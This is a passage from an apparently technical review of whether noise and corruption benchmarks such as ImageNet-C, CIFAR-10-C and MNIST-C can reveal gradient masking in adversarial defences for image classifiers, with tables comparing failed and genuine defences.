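The noise-trained network shows that the test could have detected an improvement. In a separate measurement by Ford and colleagues, that network scored 67.5% on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images, averaged over five severities, while the same architecture with ordinary training scored 40.3%. If one of the defences had removed even half of the extra errors that noise causes, the improvement would have been easy to see.

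Ford and colleagues concluded that the inventors of these defences "would have been able to determine that their methods relied on vanishing gradients" if they had run such a test. They proposed corruption robustness as a sanity check for new defences. They argued that readers should be highly sceptical of a defence that claims better ℓp robustness but shows no gain on noisy or otherwise corrupted images.

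Their conclusion goes slightly too far. The guided denoiser made no gain in noise and failed as a defence, but its gradients were usable. The original evaluation went wrong because it attacked the classifier without the denoiser. A flat result in noise suggests that a defence has not removed many errors, but it doesn't explain why the attacks missed them. An evaluator therefore can't use it to choose between BPDA, EOT and plain PGD on the complete system.

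There is also a reason to expect flat results from most of these defences. Their preprocessing produces an output close to its input, which makes them easy to attack because BPDA can treat the preprocessing step as if it did nothing. If the output also stays close to the input for noisy images, most of the noise survives, and the classifier makes much the same mistakes as before.

This argument would not apply to a step that removed Gaussian noise effectively. Such a step could raise accuracy in noise considerably and still let adversarial changes through, which would be a false pass. Three of the six defences are denoisers of some kind, so false passes could have appeared in this experiment. It was not a hard test, though, because total variance minimisation discards half the pixel values, the wavelet filtering in pixel deflection is deliberately gentle, and Liao and colleagues trained their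 denoiser on adversarial changes of at most 16/255, not on random noise.

### How far six failures can support the test

Ford and colleagues chose defences that others had already broken, so their experiment did not show whether the noise test can predict failures that are not yet known. The test wrongly passed none of the six defences, which is encouraging, but six is too few to rule out a high error rate. If the test wrongly passed 39% of all failed defences, it would still correctly fail all six in a random sample about one time in twenty.

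The six defences were also not a random sample. All of them preprocess the image, and Guo and colleagues had tested three of them in a single paper. Athalye and colleagues found that seven ICLR 2018 papers relied on obfuscated gradients, and the experiment covers only the two that used ImageNet. It leaves out, for example, stochastic activation pruning, which adds randomness inside the network, and thermometer encoding, which requires training a new network on a different form of input.

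The experiment also gives no estimate of how often the test raises false alarms, because that requires genuine defences. Ford and colleagues could not include one for ImageNet because no robust model was publicly available at the time. Some adversarially trained ImageNet networks existed, but they resisted white-box PGD only slightly better than ordinary ones. The noise-trained network is a useful check that the test responds when a network makes fewer errors in noise, but it is not a substitute for a genuine defence. In Ford and colleagues' two examples from other datasets, adversarial training improved accuracy in noise on CIFAR-10 but reduced it on handwritten digits.

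The experiment supports only the weaker version of the claim, that the noise test would have cast doubt on defences that had survived weak attacks. It revealed no masking that adaptive attacks had missed, because those attacks had already broken all six defences. The papers by Guo, Xie, Liao, Prakash and their colleagues came out between November 2017 and January 2018. Other researchers had refuted the main claims in all of them by April 2018, and the noise results followed in 2019.

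An earlier noise test might still have been useful, especially for random resizing, whose inventors believed that a stronger attack was out of reach. A flat result in noise would have given them a reason to doubt their figures without designing that attack. Their own results also contained a warning. Against the ordinary Inception-v3 network with randomisation, the single-step attack at 10/255 left 32.8% accuracy, while a much more elaborate iterative attack left 62.9%. Athalye and colleagues list single-step attacks that beat iterative ones as a sign of masking. The sign is weaker here than usual because the iterative attack had no fixed budget and looked for the smallest change that worked. For the guided denoiser, the noise test would have saved little effort, since the attack that broke it was standard PGD.

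### AAA and the use of corruption gains as evidence

One group that adopted the sanity check was Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*. Their defence, Adversarially-Trained Autoencoder Augmentation or AAA, puts an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input, in front of an existing classifier. The layout resembles that of the guided denoiser, but the training takes account of an attacker who knows about the whole system. If G is the autoencoder, φ its weights and F the classifier, training looks for

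min over φ of E[ max over δ of L(F(G(x + δ)), y) ]

where δ is the attacker's change, found with PGD. The classifier's own weights stay fixed, so AAA is in effect adversarial training of a larger network whose later layers are frozen. It addresses the specific weakness that broke the guided denoiser.

Vaishnavi and colleagues trained one autoencoder to protect three CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each complete system with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, using ten random starts. They compared the results with adversarial training of each classifier separately:

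| Classifier | Robust accuracy with AAA | Robust accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 45.3% | 45.9% |
| VGG-19 | 42.9% | 39.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 45.2% | 36.4% |

They then measured how much each method changed accuracy on CIFAR-10-C relative to the undefended classifier. AAA and adversarial training gave similar results on the ResNet, but AAA did better on the two weaker classifiers. Citing Ford and colleagues, they concluded that AAA "appears to not rely on gradient shattering". In their abstract, they describe robustness to natural corruptions as "strongly indicative of true adversarial robustness".

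This reverses the original argument. Ford and colleagues found that six failed defences showed no gain in noise. Inferring that a defence with a gain has not failed requires knowing that failed defences rarely show a gain, and six preprocessing defences cannot establish that. The theory doesn't help either, since a low error rate in noise puts no lower limit on the distance to the nearest error. CIFAR-10-C also covers more than Gaussian noise. The version that Vaishnavi and colleagues used has 19 corruptions, and an autoencoder could learn to undo some of them without moving the nearest adversarial example any further away.

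The rest of their evidence is more persuasive. AAA has no random or non-differentiable step, and they ran PGD through the complete system. On the ResNet, AAA's robust accuracy is almost the same as adversarial training's, as one would expect if the two methods work in the same way. They also designed two attacks on the autoencoder itself, neither of which broke the defence. One added the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss that PGD maximises, and the other tried to make its internal code for an image resemble the code for an image of another class.

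But PGD and its variants all follow gradients, and a network can learn to mask its gradients during training even if nothing in its design forces it to. A gain on CIFAR-10-C does not rule this out. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would test for it directly. If AAA's accuracy stayed near 45% under that attack, the case for genuine robustness would be much stronger, whereas a collapse in accuracy would mean AAA was a false pass.

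## The adversarially trained MNIST model

A false alarm can only occur with a defence that works, and the best-known case is a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the digits are white on a black background. The network resists the attacks it was designed for, but it makes far more errors on noisy images than an ordinary network does.

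### Robust accuracy at 0.3

The threat model lets an attacker change each of the 784 pixel values by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of the same design classifies 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% after one step of the fast gradient sign method. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against 40 steps of PGD scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% against their strongest attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

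They then invited other researchers to attack the network, and its robust accuracy barely changed. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, cite a later attack that reduced it to 88.79%. Their own ℓ∞ attacks, some of which didn't use the network's gradients, reduced it to 88%. None of the work they cite proves a lower limit on the network's robust accuracy, but it stayed close to 88% under all these attacks, which is enough to call the network a genuine defence against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3.

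### How thresholding cancels small changes

The network is small enough to inspect. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer uses only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three has a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and outputs zero until the pixel's value x passes a threshold. For one of the networks in the public challenge, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the three filters as approximately

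0.60 · max(0, x − 0.3)

1.34 · max(0, x − 0.3)

0.86 · max(0, x − 0.7)

An attacker can raise a black background pixel (x = 0) to 0.3 at most, and the second filter's output is zero over that whole range. For a white pixel (x = 1), the output is 0.94, and lowering the pixel to 0.7 reduces it to 0.54. The attack can therefore weaken the digit's strokes but can't create new ones. Hundreds of small changes to the background, which add up to a large effect in an ordinary network, have almost no effect here.

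This works because MNIST images are nearly black and white. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. If a network rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker could push only those 6% (about 47 pixels) across the midpoint. The same paper reports that rounding the inputs of an ordinary network makes it about as robust as the adversarially trained one. Schott and colleagues found a larger gap, with their rounding network keeping 64% accuracy at 0.3, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network and 0% for an ordinary one.

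Thresholding filters contribute to the model's robustness but don't fully explain it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that adversarial training needs far fewer images when these filters are built into the network. But when Mądry and colleagues tried to copy the learned features by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

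### Results in noise and on MNIST-C

Ford and colleagues compared the network with an ordinary one on several kinds of random change:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Gaussian noise along the 100 main directions in which digits vary | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Pepper noise, affecting 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
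| Random spatial distortion | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The thresholds explain why the adversarially trained network did worse under Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.3, the noise raises about 16% of background pixels above 0.3, which switches on filters that no permitted attack could. The network did better only under spatial distortion, which moves the strokes instead of adding specks to the background.

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) introduced a broader benchmark of 15 corruptions for digits, including noise, blur, fog, rotation and superimposed lines. Counting clean images as a sixteenth condition, the adversarially trained network averaged 80.06% accuracy and an ordinary network 91.21%. Brightening the image hurt the adversarially trained network most, with 44.64% accuracy against the ordinary network's 97.32%. With impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, it scored 57.47% against 95.20%. But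 with shot noise, which leaves black pixels black, the two networks scored almost the same, 98.05% and 98.26%. This pattern would be expected from a network that fails when its background filters switch on.

The ordinary network in this comparison had a different architecture, which could have distorted the results. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with matching architectures in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. The adversarially trained network was still less accurate on average, at 75.6% against 86.9% for the ordinary one, and still did worse on brightness and impulse noise. But it did better on fog, at 63% against 50%, whereas Mu and Gilmer had measured 65% for the adversarially trained network and 92% for their ordinary one.

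### Other digit defences on MNIST-C

Every defence that Mu and Gilmer tested scored below the ordinary network. Two other adversarially trained networks averaged 78.86% and 81.14%. A capsule network, which its inventors proposed as a way to detect adversarial images by reconstructing them, averaged 77.60%. Schott and colleagues' classifier, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), averaged 82.46%. It has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the image.

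These losses are false alarms only if the defence is genuine, and the evidence for that varies. The clearest case comes from Rusak and colleagues, who also tested a network with certified robustness, meaning a proof guarantees part of its robust accuracy. It averaged 68.6% on MNIST-C, compared with 74.3% for its ordinary counterpart. Because of the proof, no future attack can show that this false alarm was a correct detection.

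The evidence for ABS comes from its inventors, who tested it with a wide range of attacks, including one designed for it. At an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, ABS kept 80% accuracy, compared with 8% for an ordinary network. They also derived a lower limit on the distance to the nearest error, averaging 0.69, by assuming that the classifier's internal search finds the best match. At an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, however, ABS kept only 8% accuracy, while a version that rounds its inputs kept 77%. The capsule network's loss is harder to interpret because Mu and Gilmer tested it on corruptions but did not attack it.

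The result for ABS also depends on the choice of corruption. On images with an inverted stripe, ABS scored 24.39% against the ordinary network's 91.47%, but it beat that network on impulse noise. Schott and colleagues also searched for the smallest Gaussian noise that changed each classifier's answer. Its median length was 5.2 for an ordinary network, 5.4 for the adversarially trained one and 10.9 for ABS. ABS would therefore have passed a test with Gaussian noise, in line with its ℓ2 robustness, but its MNIST-C average counts against it.

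### Why the half-space formula fails

Ford and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the network's departure from linear behaviour, and the size of that departure is easy to estimate.

Suppose that a linear classifier with two classes spreads its weight evenly over k pixels and withstands every change of up to 0.3 per pixel to a certain image. Its nearest error is then more than 0.3√k away in ℓ2 distance. By the half-space formula, its error rate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is

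μ < Φ(−0.3√k / 0.3) = Φ(−√k)

With only ten pixels, that is less than one error in a thousand noisy copies. The adversarially trained network appears to withstand such changes on almost 89% of test images, but it classifies only 78% of noisy images correctly. Even if it misclassified every noisy copy of the remaining images, it would still have to misclassify about 12% of the noisy copies of the images on which it appears robust.

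Thresholding makes this possible. In a linear model, changing a pixel by 0.6 has twice the effect of changing it by 0.3, but in the second filter above, raising a background pixel by 0.3 has no effect, while raising it by 0.6 adds 0.40. The decision boundary is therefore far away in directions that change every pixel a little, but close in directions that change a few pixels a lot. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, which is also the typical length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, but only the noise changes some pixels enough to cross the thresholds.

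The isoperimetric inequality still holds for this network, but only around noisy images, whose background pixels are no longer at 0. The network's ℓ∞ robustness depends on those pixels being 0, as they are in clean images.

### Masked gradients under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks

An attacker who is allowed to change a few pixels by a large amount can exploit the same weakness. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit of 0.3 per pixel and fooled the network with changes that were hard to see. Schott and colleagues found that changing four pixels was enough to fool the network on half the test images, compared with nine pixels for an ordinary network.

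Gradient attacks had largely missed this. Mądry and colleagues reported that their network kept "quite good accuracy" against PGD at ℓ2 distances as large as 4.5. Schott and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original, using only the network's predicted classes. At a distance of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy against a version of PGD but only 37% against the Boundary Attack. The median distance to an error was more than 5 when measured with PGD and 1.4 with the Boundary Attack.

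Tramèr and Boneh confirmed the masking on their own copy of the network. They limited attacks to an ℓ2 distance of 2 or an ℓ1 distance of 10, where ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Each figure below is the accuracy on 1,000 test images. The gradient-free attacks are the Boundary Attack for ℓ2 and the Pointwise Attack for ℓ1. The Pointwise Attack adds random specks until the network misclassifies the image, then removes as many as it can.

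| Training | ℓ2: PGD | ℓ2: gradient-free | ℓ2: all attacks | ℓ1: gradient attack | ℓ1: gradient-free | ℓ1: all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% | 13.0% | 72.1% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% | 70.4% | 89.7% | 68.0% |

Gradient attacks normally do better than gradient-free ones because they use more information. Against the ℓ∞-trained network, gradient-free attacks do better, which is a sign of gradient masking. Against all the attacks combined, the network is hardly more robust than an ordinary one under either limit.

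The filters explain the reversal. A background pixel (x = 0) is well below the first threshold, so the strongly weighted filters output zero and have zero slope. An ℓ2 attacker is allowed to push some pixels past 0.3, but the gradient gives almost no information about which ones to choose. The zero slope doesn't hinder PGD within the ℓ∞ bound, because no permitted change can switch the background filters on. Tramèr and Boneh found no masking under that bound, where PGD left 91.1% accuracy and a gradient-free attack left 98.5%.

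Networks trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ gradient attacks at the same time also learned thresholds, which gave them real ℓ∞ robustness but masked their gradients under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits. The better of the two networks had an ℓ2 accuracy of 75.7% against PGD but 56.0% against all attacks. Training against PGD can lead to masking because masking is one way to defeat PGD.

### Whether the alarm was false

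Schott and colleagues describe the ℓ∞-trained network as overfitting to the ℓ∞ limit. Tramèr and Boneh consider that label somewhat unfair, since the network achieves the robustness it was trained for. They also prove that, for a simple artificial classification task, no classifier can do better than guessing, on average, against suitably chosen ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Robustness limited to one threat model may therefore be unavoidable, and it is not evidence of gradient masking.

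A network can have such narrow robustness without gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh also trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks, and its accuracy fell to 16.4% under all their ℓ1 attacks combined. A gradient attack alone reduced it to 19.4%, so an ordinary evaluation would have revealed the weakness. The MNIST network's ℓ2 accuracy was at most 11.3%, but an evaluation with PGD would have put it at 78.1%.

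The noise test therefore gave a false alarm about the network's main claim, robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, but it correctly cast doubt on the ℓ2 robustness that PGD had suggested. This is expected, since the theory behind the test concerns ℓ2 distance. Schott and colleagues had already used the Boundary Attack to expose the ℓ2 weakness in 2018. The drop in noise accuracy was also a poor measure of that weakness. The network made seven times as many errors in Gaussian noise as an ordinary network, but its nearest known ℓ2 errors were slightly further away, at a median distance of 1.4 compared with 1.1.

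## Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on full corruption suites

Photograph classifiers are a better test of whether genuine defences usually pass corruption benchmarks, because colour photographs lack the nearly black-and-white pixels that make the MNIST model a special case. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on noisy images, but average accuracy over a full set of corruptions may rise or fall. Two adversarially trained ImageNet networks improved on neither measure.

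### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where Δ is the set of changes δ that the threat model permits. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Training on random noise replaces the maximum with an average over random changes.

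Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a genuine defence. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the result depends on the attack used in training. A single gradient step takes little compute, but a network can learn to resist that step and remain vulnerable to longer attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 kept 84.9% clean accuracy but had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while three refined single-step methods reached 36–42%.

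Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, more so at larger bounds. With the most robust of those methods, clean accuracy was 89% at a training bound of 2/255, 86% at 4/255 and 80% at 8/255. A network that misclassifies a clean photograph will usually misclassify a foggy copy too, so this loss also lowers corruption scores.

### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10-C

Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack and so counts as a genuine defence. They compared it with an ordinary network of the same type. These are some of their results, averaged over the five severities:

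| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% |

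Glass blur and the three types of noise account for more than the whole gain in the average. On the other eleven corruptions, the adversarially trained network was about 1.5 points less accurate. The average leaves out Gaussian noise, and including it would probably have raised the gain further.

The accuracy gap grows with severity. At the mildest contrast and fog settings, the adversarially trained network was about 8 points behind, which matches the difference in clean accuracy. At the highest severity, it scored 55.3% against 85.7% on contrast and 44.2% against 76.6% on fog.

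Whether this defence passes depends on how one averages the results. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues compared what appears to be the same adversarially trained network with another ordinary one. The adversarially trained network had a higher average accuracy (81% against 77%) but a worse mean corruption error (108 against 100), calculated with the ordinary network in place of AlexNet. Dividing by the ordinary network's errors gives great weight to corruptions that it handles well. For brightness, the error rate rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6. For shot noise, it fell from 32% to 17%, a ratio of about 0.5, which is too small a reduction to offset the increase for brightness.

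### The effect of the training bound

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, at a range of ℓ∞ bounds. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with ordinary training and 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255. At 8/255, the usual bound for a defence, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

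That is a false alarm, and the ranking is misleading too. Adversarial robustness extends little beyond the bound used in training, so a network trained at 1/255 is much less protected than one trained at 8/255, yet its corruption score is almost nine points higher. Kireev and colleagues blame the loss of clean accuracy, which was under two points at 1/255 but lowers the corruption score at larger bounds. They attribute the difference from Ford and colleagues' result to the choice of network and training settings. If they are right, the same defence at the same bound can pass or fail on its average corruption score for reasons unrelated to attacks.

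They also trained networks against ℓ2 attacks and published the accuracy on each corruption:

| ℓ2 training bound | Average of 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

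At a bound of 1, the average was slightly lower than without a defence, but accuracy in Gaussian noise was 31 points higher. (This network needs some caution, because they trained it with a single-step attack and did not publish its robust accuracy. They did attack the network trained at 0.1, and found it much more robust to ℓ2 changes than an ordinary one.)

The half-space formula helps explain why such a small bound makes so much difference. Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a σ of about 0.04 to 0.10, depending on severity, and an average length of 2.2 to 5.3, which is 22 to 53 times the training bound of 0.1. If a linear classifier's nearest error were exactly 0.1 from the image, it would classify about 91% of the noisy copies correctly, averaged over the five severities. If the image lay on the decision boundary, it would classify 50% correctly, so moving the boundary 0.1 away would remove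 most of the errors.

By the same calculation, a linear classifier whose nearest error is 0.5 away would make practically no errors at any of these noise levels, so a larger distance could not improve its score. In the table, accuracy in Gaussian noise barely changes between bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. Noise at these levels can show that the distance to a network's nearest error has grown, but it is a poor measure of how much.

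### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev and colleagues also found that training on noise can make a network fit one noise level σ, which they call σ-overfitting. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to every training image, then measured the loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on both sides, so the network did worse on images with less noise than it had seen in training.

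In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.05 nearly always has a length close to 2.77. Training on this noise minimises the average loss on a sphere of that radius but does not constrain the loss inside it. Adversarial training searches for the worst point anywhere within its bound, and the adversarially trained network showed no such dip.

Training on half clean and half noisy images mostly solved the problem. With the best σ for each method, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. The gain was larger on 100 ImageNet classes, where accuracy was 47.5% with ordinary training, 46.7% with only noisy images and 55.2% with the mixture. Some overfitting remained on the ImageNet images even with the mixture, as the loss was about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45.

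A noise test at a single σ can mislead, especially if the defence involved training on noise, because a network may do very well at the noise level it was trained on and poorly at half that level. Plotting accuracy over a range of σ, starting at zero, would reveal this.

### High and low frequencies

Yin and colleagues attribute the gains and losses to the frequencies that each corruption changes. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary gradually across the picture and make up its broad light and dark areas, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect those frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies and so adds far more fine detail than a photograph normally has.

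To test sensitivity to different frequencies, one experiment added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, always with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate for each pattern. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the lowest.

They then repeated the comparison with random noise of length 8, filtered to part of the frequency range. On the lowest-frequency noise, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one, but the adversarially trained network was much more accurate on high-frequency noise. Adversarial training evidently made the network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which helps in noise but hurts when fog or low contrast weakens those patterns.

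The remaining adversarial examples fit this account. The changes PGD found against the ordinary network contained more high-frequency energy than natural images do. Those it found against the adversarially trained network were shifted towards low frequencies and had a spectrum like that of natural images.

The account has limits, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in a photograph.

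A much simpler method produces the same pattern of gains and losses. Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a filter that removed high frequencies, and it averaged 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, two points above the adversarially trained network. They did not expect the filter to stop attacks, because the ordinary network was fragile at nearly every frequency and an attacker could look for errors at low frequencies.

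### Losses in noise on ImageNet-C

The results on ImageNet are less favourable to the noise test. Rusak and colleagues compared two adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones:

| Images | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Shot noise | 27.0% | 19.1% | 34.3% | 34.4% |
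| Impulse noise | 23.8% | 12.4% | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 resisted attacks, at least very small ones. At an ℓ∞ bound of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, it kept 58.5% accuracy, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary network. But its clean accuracy was about 15 points lower, at 60.5% compared with 75.2%.

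Even after allowing for that loss, whether the adversarially trained network passes on Gaussian noise depends on the measure. Its accuracy fell by 40 points, compared with 46 for the ordinary network, but it kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy (34% versus 39%). It clearly fails on fog, where it lost almost all its accuracy.

Image compression may be part of the problem. Rusak and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed, and Ford and colleagues found that this compression can greatly change the result of a noise test. Their noise-trained ImageNet network beat the ordinary one by 27 points when they added Gaussian noise directly, without saving the images, but by less than 4 points on the published files. But compression doesn't always hide an improvement. One of Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained networks scored 58% on the same Gaussian noise files,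 twice the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy.

The noise in ImageNet-C is also stronger than in CIFAR-10-C, with σ from 0.08 to 0.38 compared with about 0.04 to 0.10, so ImageNet-C could miss a gain that appears only in weaker noise. On their 100 ImageNet classes, Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained against small ℓ2 changes had a slightly lower loss in weak noise than an ordinary one. Even with the best training bounds they found, adversarial training improved average corruption accuracy on those classes by less than one percentage point.

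### Average scores compared with noise scores

The table shows how adversarial training changed accuracy in percentage points. The noise column averages three types of noise for each network.

| Adversarially trained network | Source | All corruptions | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 | Ford and colleagues | +4.6 | +19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 bound of 0.1 | Kireev and colleagues | +8.8 | +28.7 |
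| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 bound of 1 | Kireev and colleagues | −0.9 | +24.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Rusak and colleagues | −10.1 | −9.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Rusak and colleagues | −10.0 | −1.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the noise score is a better measure than the average across all corruptions. All three networks gained at least 19 points on the noise score, while the changes in their averages ranged from a small loss to a moderate gain. Relying on the average would wrongly flag genuine defences, mostly because fog, contrast and lost clean accuracy lower it.

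On ImageNet, neither score distinguishes genuine defences from failed ones. The two adversarially trained networks did no better in noise than Ford and colleagues' six failed defences. The evidence that genuine defences improve in noise comes from CIFAR-10, but the failed defences that showed no gain were tested on ImageNet, so a convincing test would need both kinds on the same dataset with the same noise. The single-step networks that score 0% under AutoAttack would be good candidates for the failed defences, because their training closely resembles that of genuine ones.

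A large accuracy gain on noisy images does not prove adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 either. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a set of image transformations previously tuned for clean accuracy. It raised average accuracy on noisy images by about 18 points, compared with 14 for adversarial training in the same experiment, and had the best overall corruption score, at 86%. AutoAugment does not train networks against attacks, and networks without such training normally have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. Because the AutoAugment network scored higher on noise, any threshold low enough to accept the adversarially trained network would also accept it.

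Newer adversarially trained models still have lower clean accuracy, which Kireev and colleagues blamed for low averages. In *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), five kinds of adversarial training gave clean accuracy of 80–85%, compared with 94% for ordinary training. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 47–49%, compared with 0% for ordinary training. *VanillaBench* found a smaller but consistent gap in clean accuracy, of 4.8 to 7.8 points, between robust CIFAR-10 models and ordinary models with the same architecture. However, some models robust to ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of the ordinary reference model, so lower clean accuracy should cause fewer false alarms among these models.

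On ImageNet, the model that best withstands attacks may differ from the one that best withstands corruptions. In *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing robust classifiers, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) highlight an adversarially trained Swin-B network with 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. For ImageNet-C, they instead highlight MAE-ViT-H, with a mean corruption error of 31.4.

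More training data and larger models can also improve corruption scores without any defence. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an average ImageNet-C failure rate of 39.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone and 21.3% for a large vision transformer also trained on a much bigger image collection. This 18-point gap is larger than the effect of adversarial training in any of the averages above, so comparing a new defence with an older or smaller undefended network could easily produce a false pass.

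## Models trained on noise and corruptions

Training on noisy images improves accuracy in noise with much less compute than adversarial training. It also makes a corruption test easy to pass, because the training images contain the same changes as the test images, or similar ones. Networks trained this way usually show little adversarial robustness when attacked. The exception is a classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, since its accuracy in noise can be used to prove adversarial robustness.

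### A network trained on ten perturbations

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) compared the two kinds of training directly. They grouped some ImageNet classes into five broad ones (bird, dog, insect, primate and fish), with 10,000 images each, and trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish them. Repeating the experiments with ResNet-50 led to the same conclusions.

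They began with 17 perturbations. They dropped JPEG compression and colour quantisation, which hardly affected an ordinary network, and kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur. That left ten: Gaussian noise, periodic artefacts, obstruction by a square mask, defocus blur, translation, rotation, vertical flips, and changes of contrast, brightness and colour. The score for each is

score = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on clean images

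so a network that loses nothing scores 1. One network trained on all ten perturbations. Four others trained on adversarial examples from either the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or PGD, in a standard version or one that aims for the class the network considers least likely. The attack limit varied at random between roughly 1/255 and 13/255.

| Training | Average of ten perturbations | Gaussian noise | White-box PGD |
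|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| All ten perturbations | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| FGSM | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| FGSM, least likely class | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| PGD, least likely class | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

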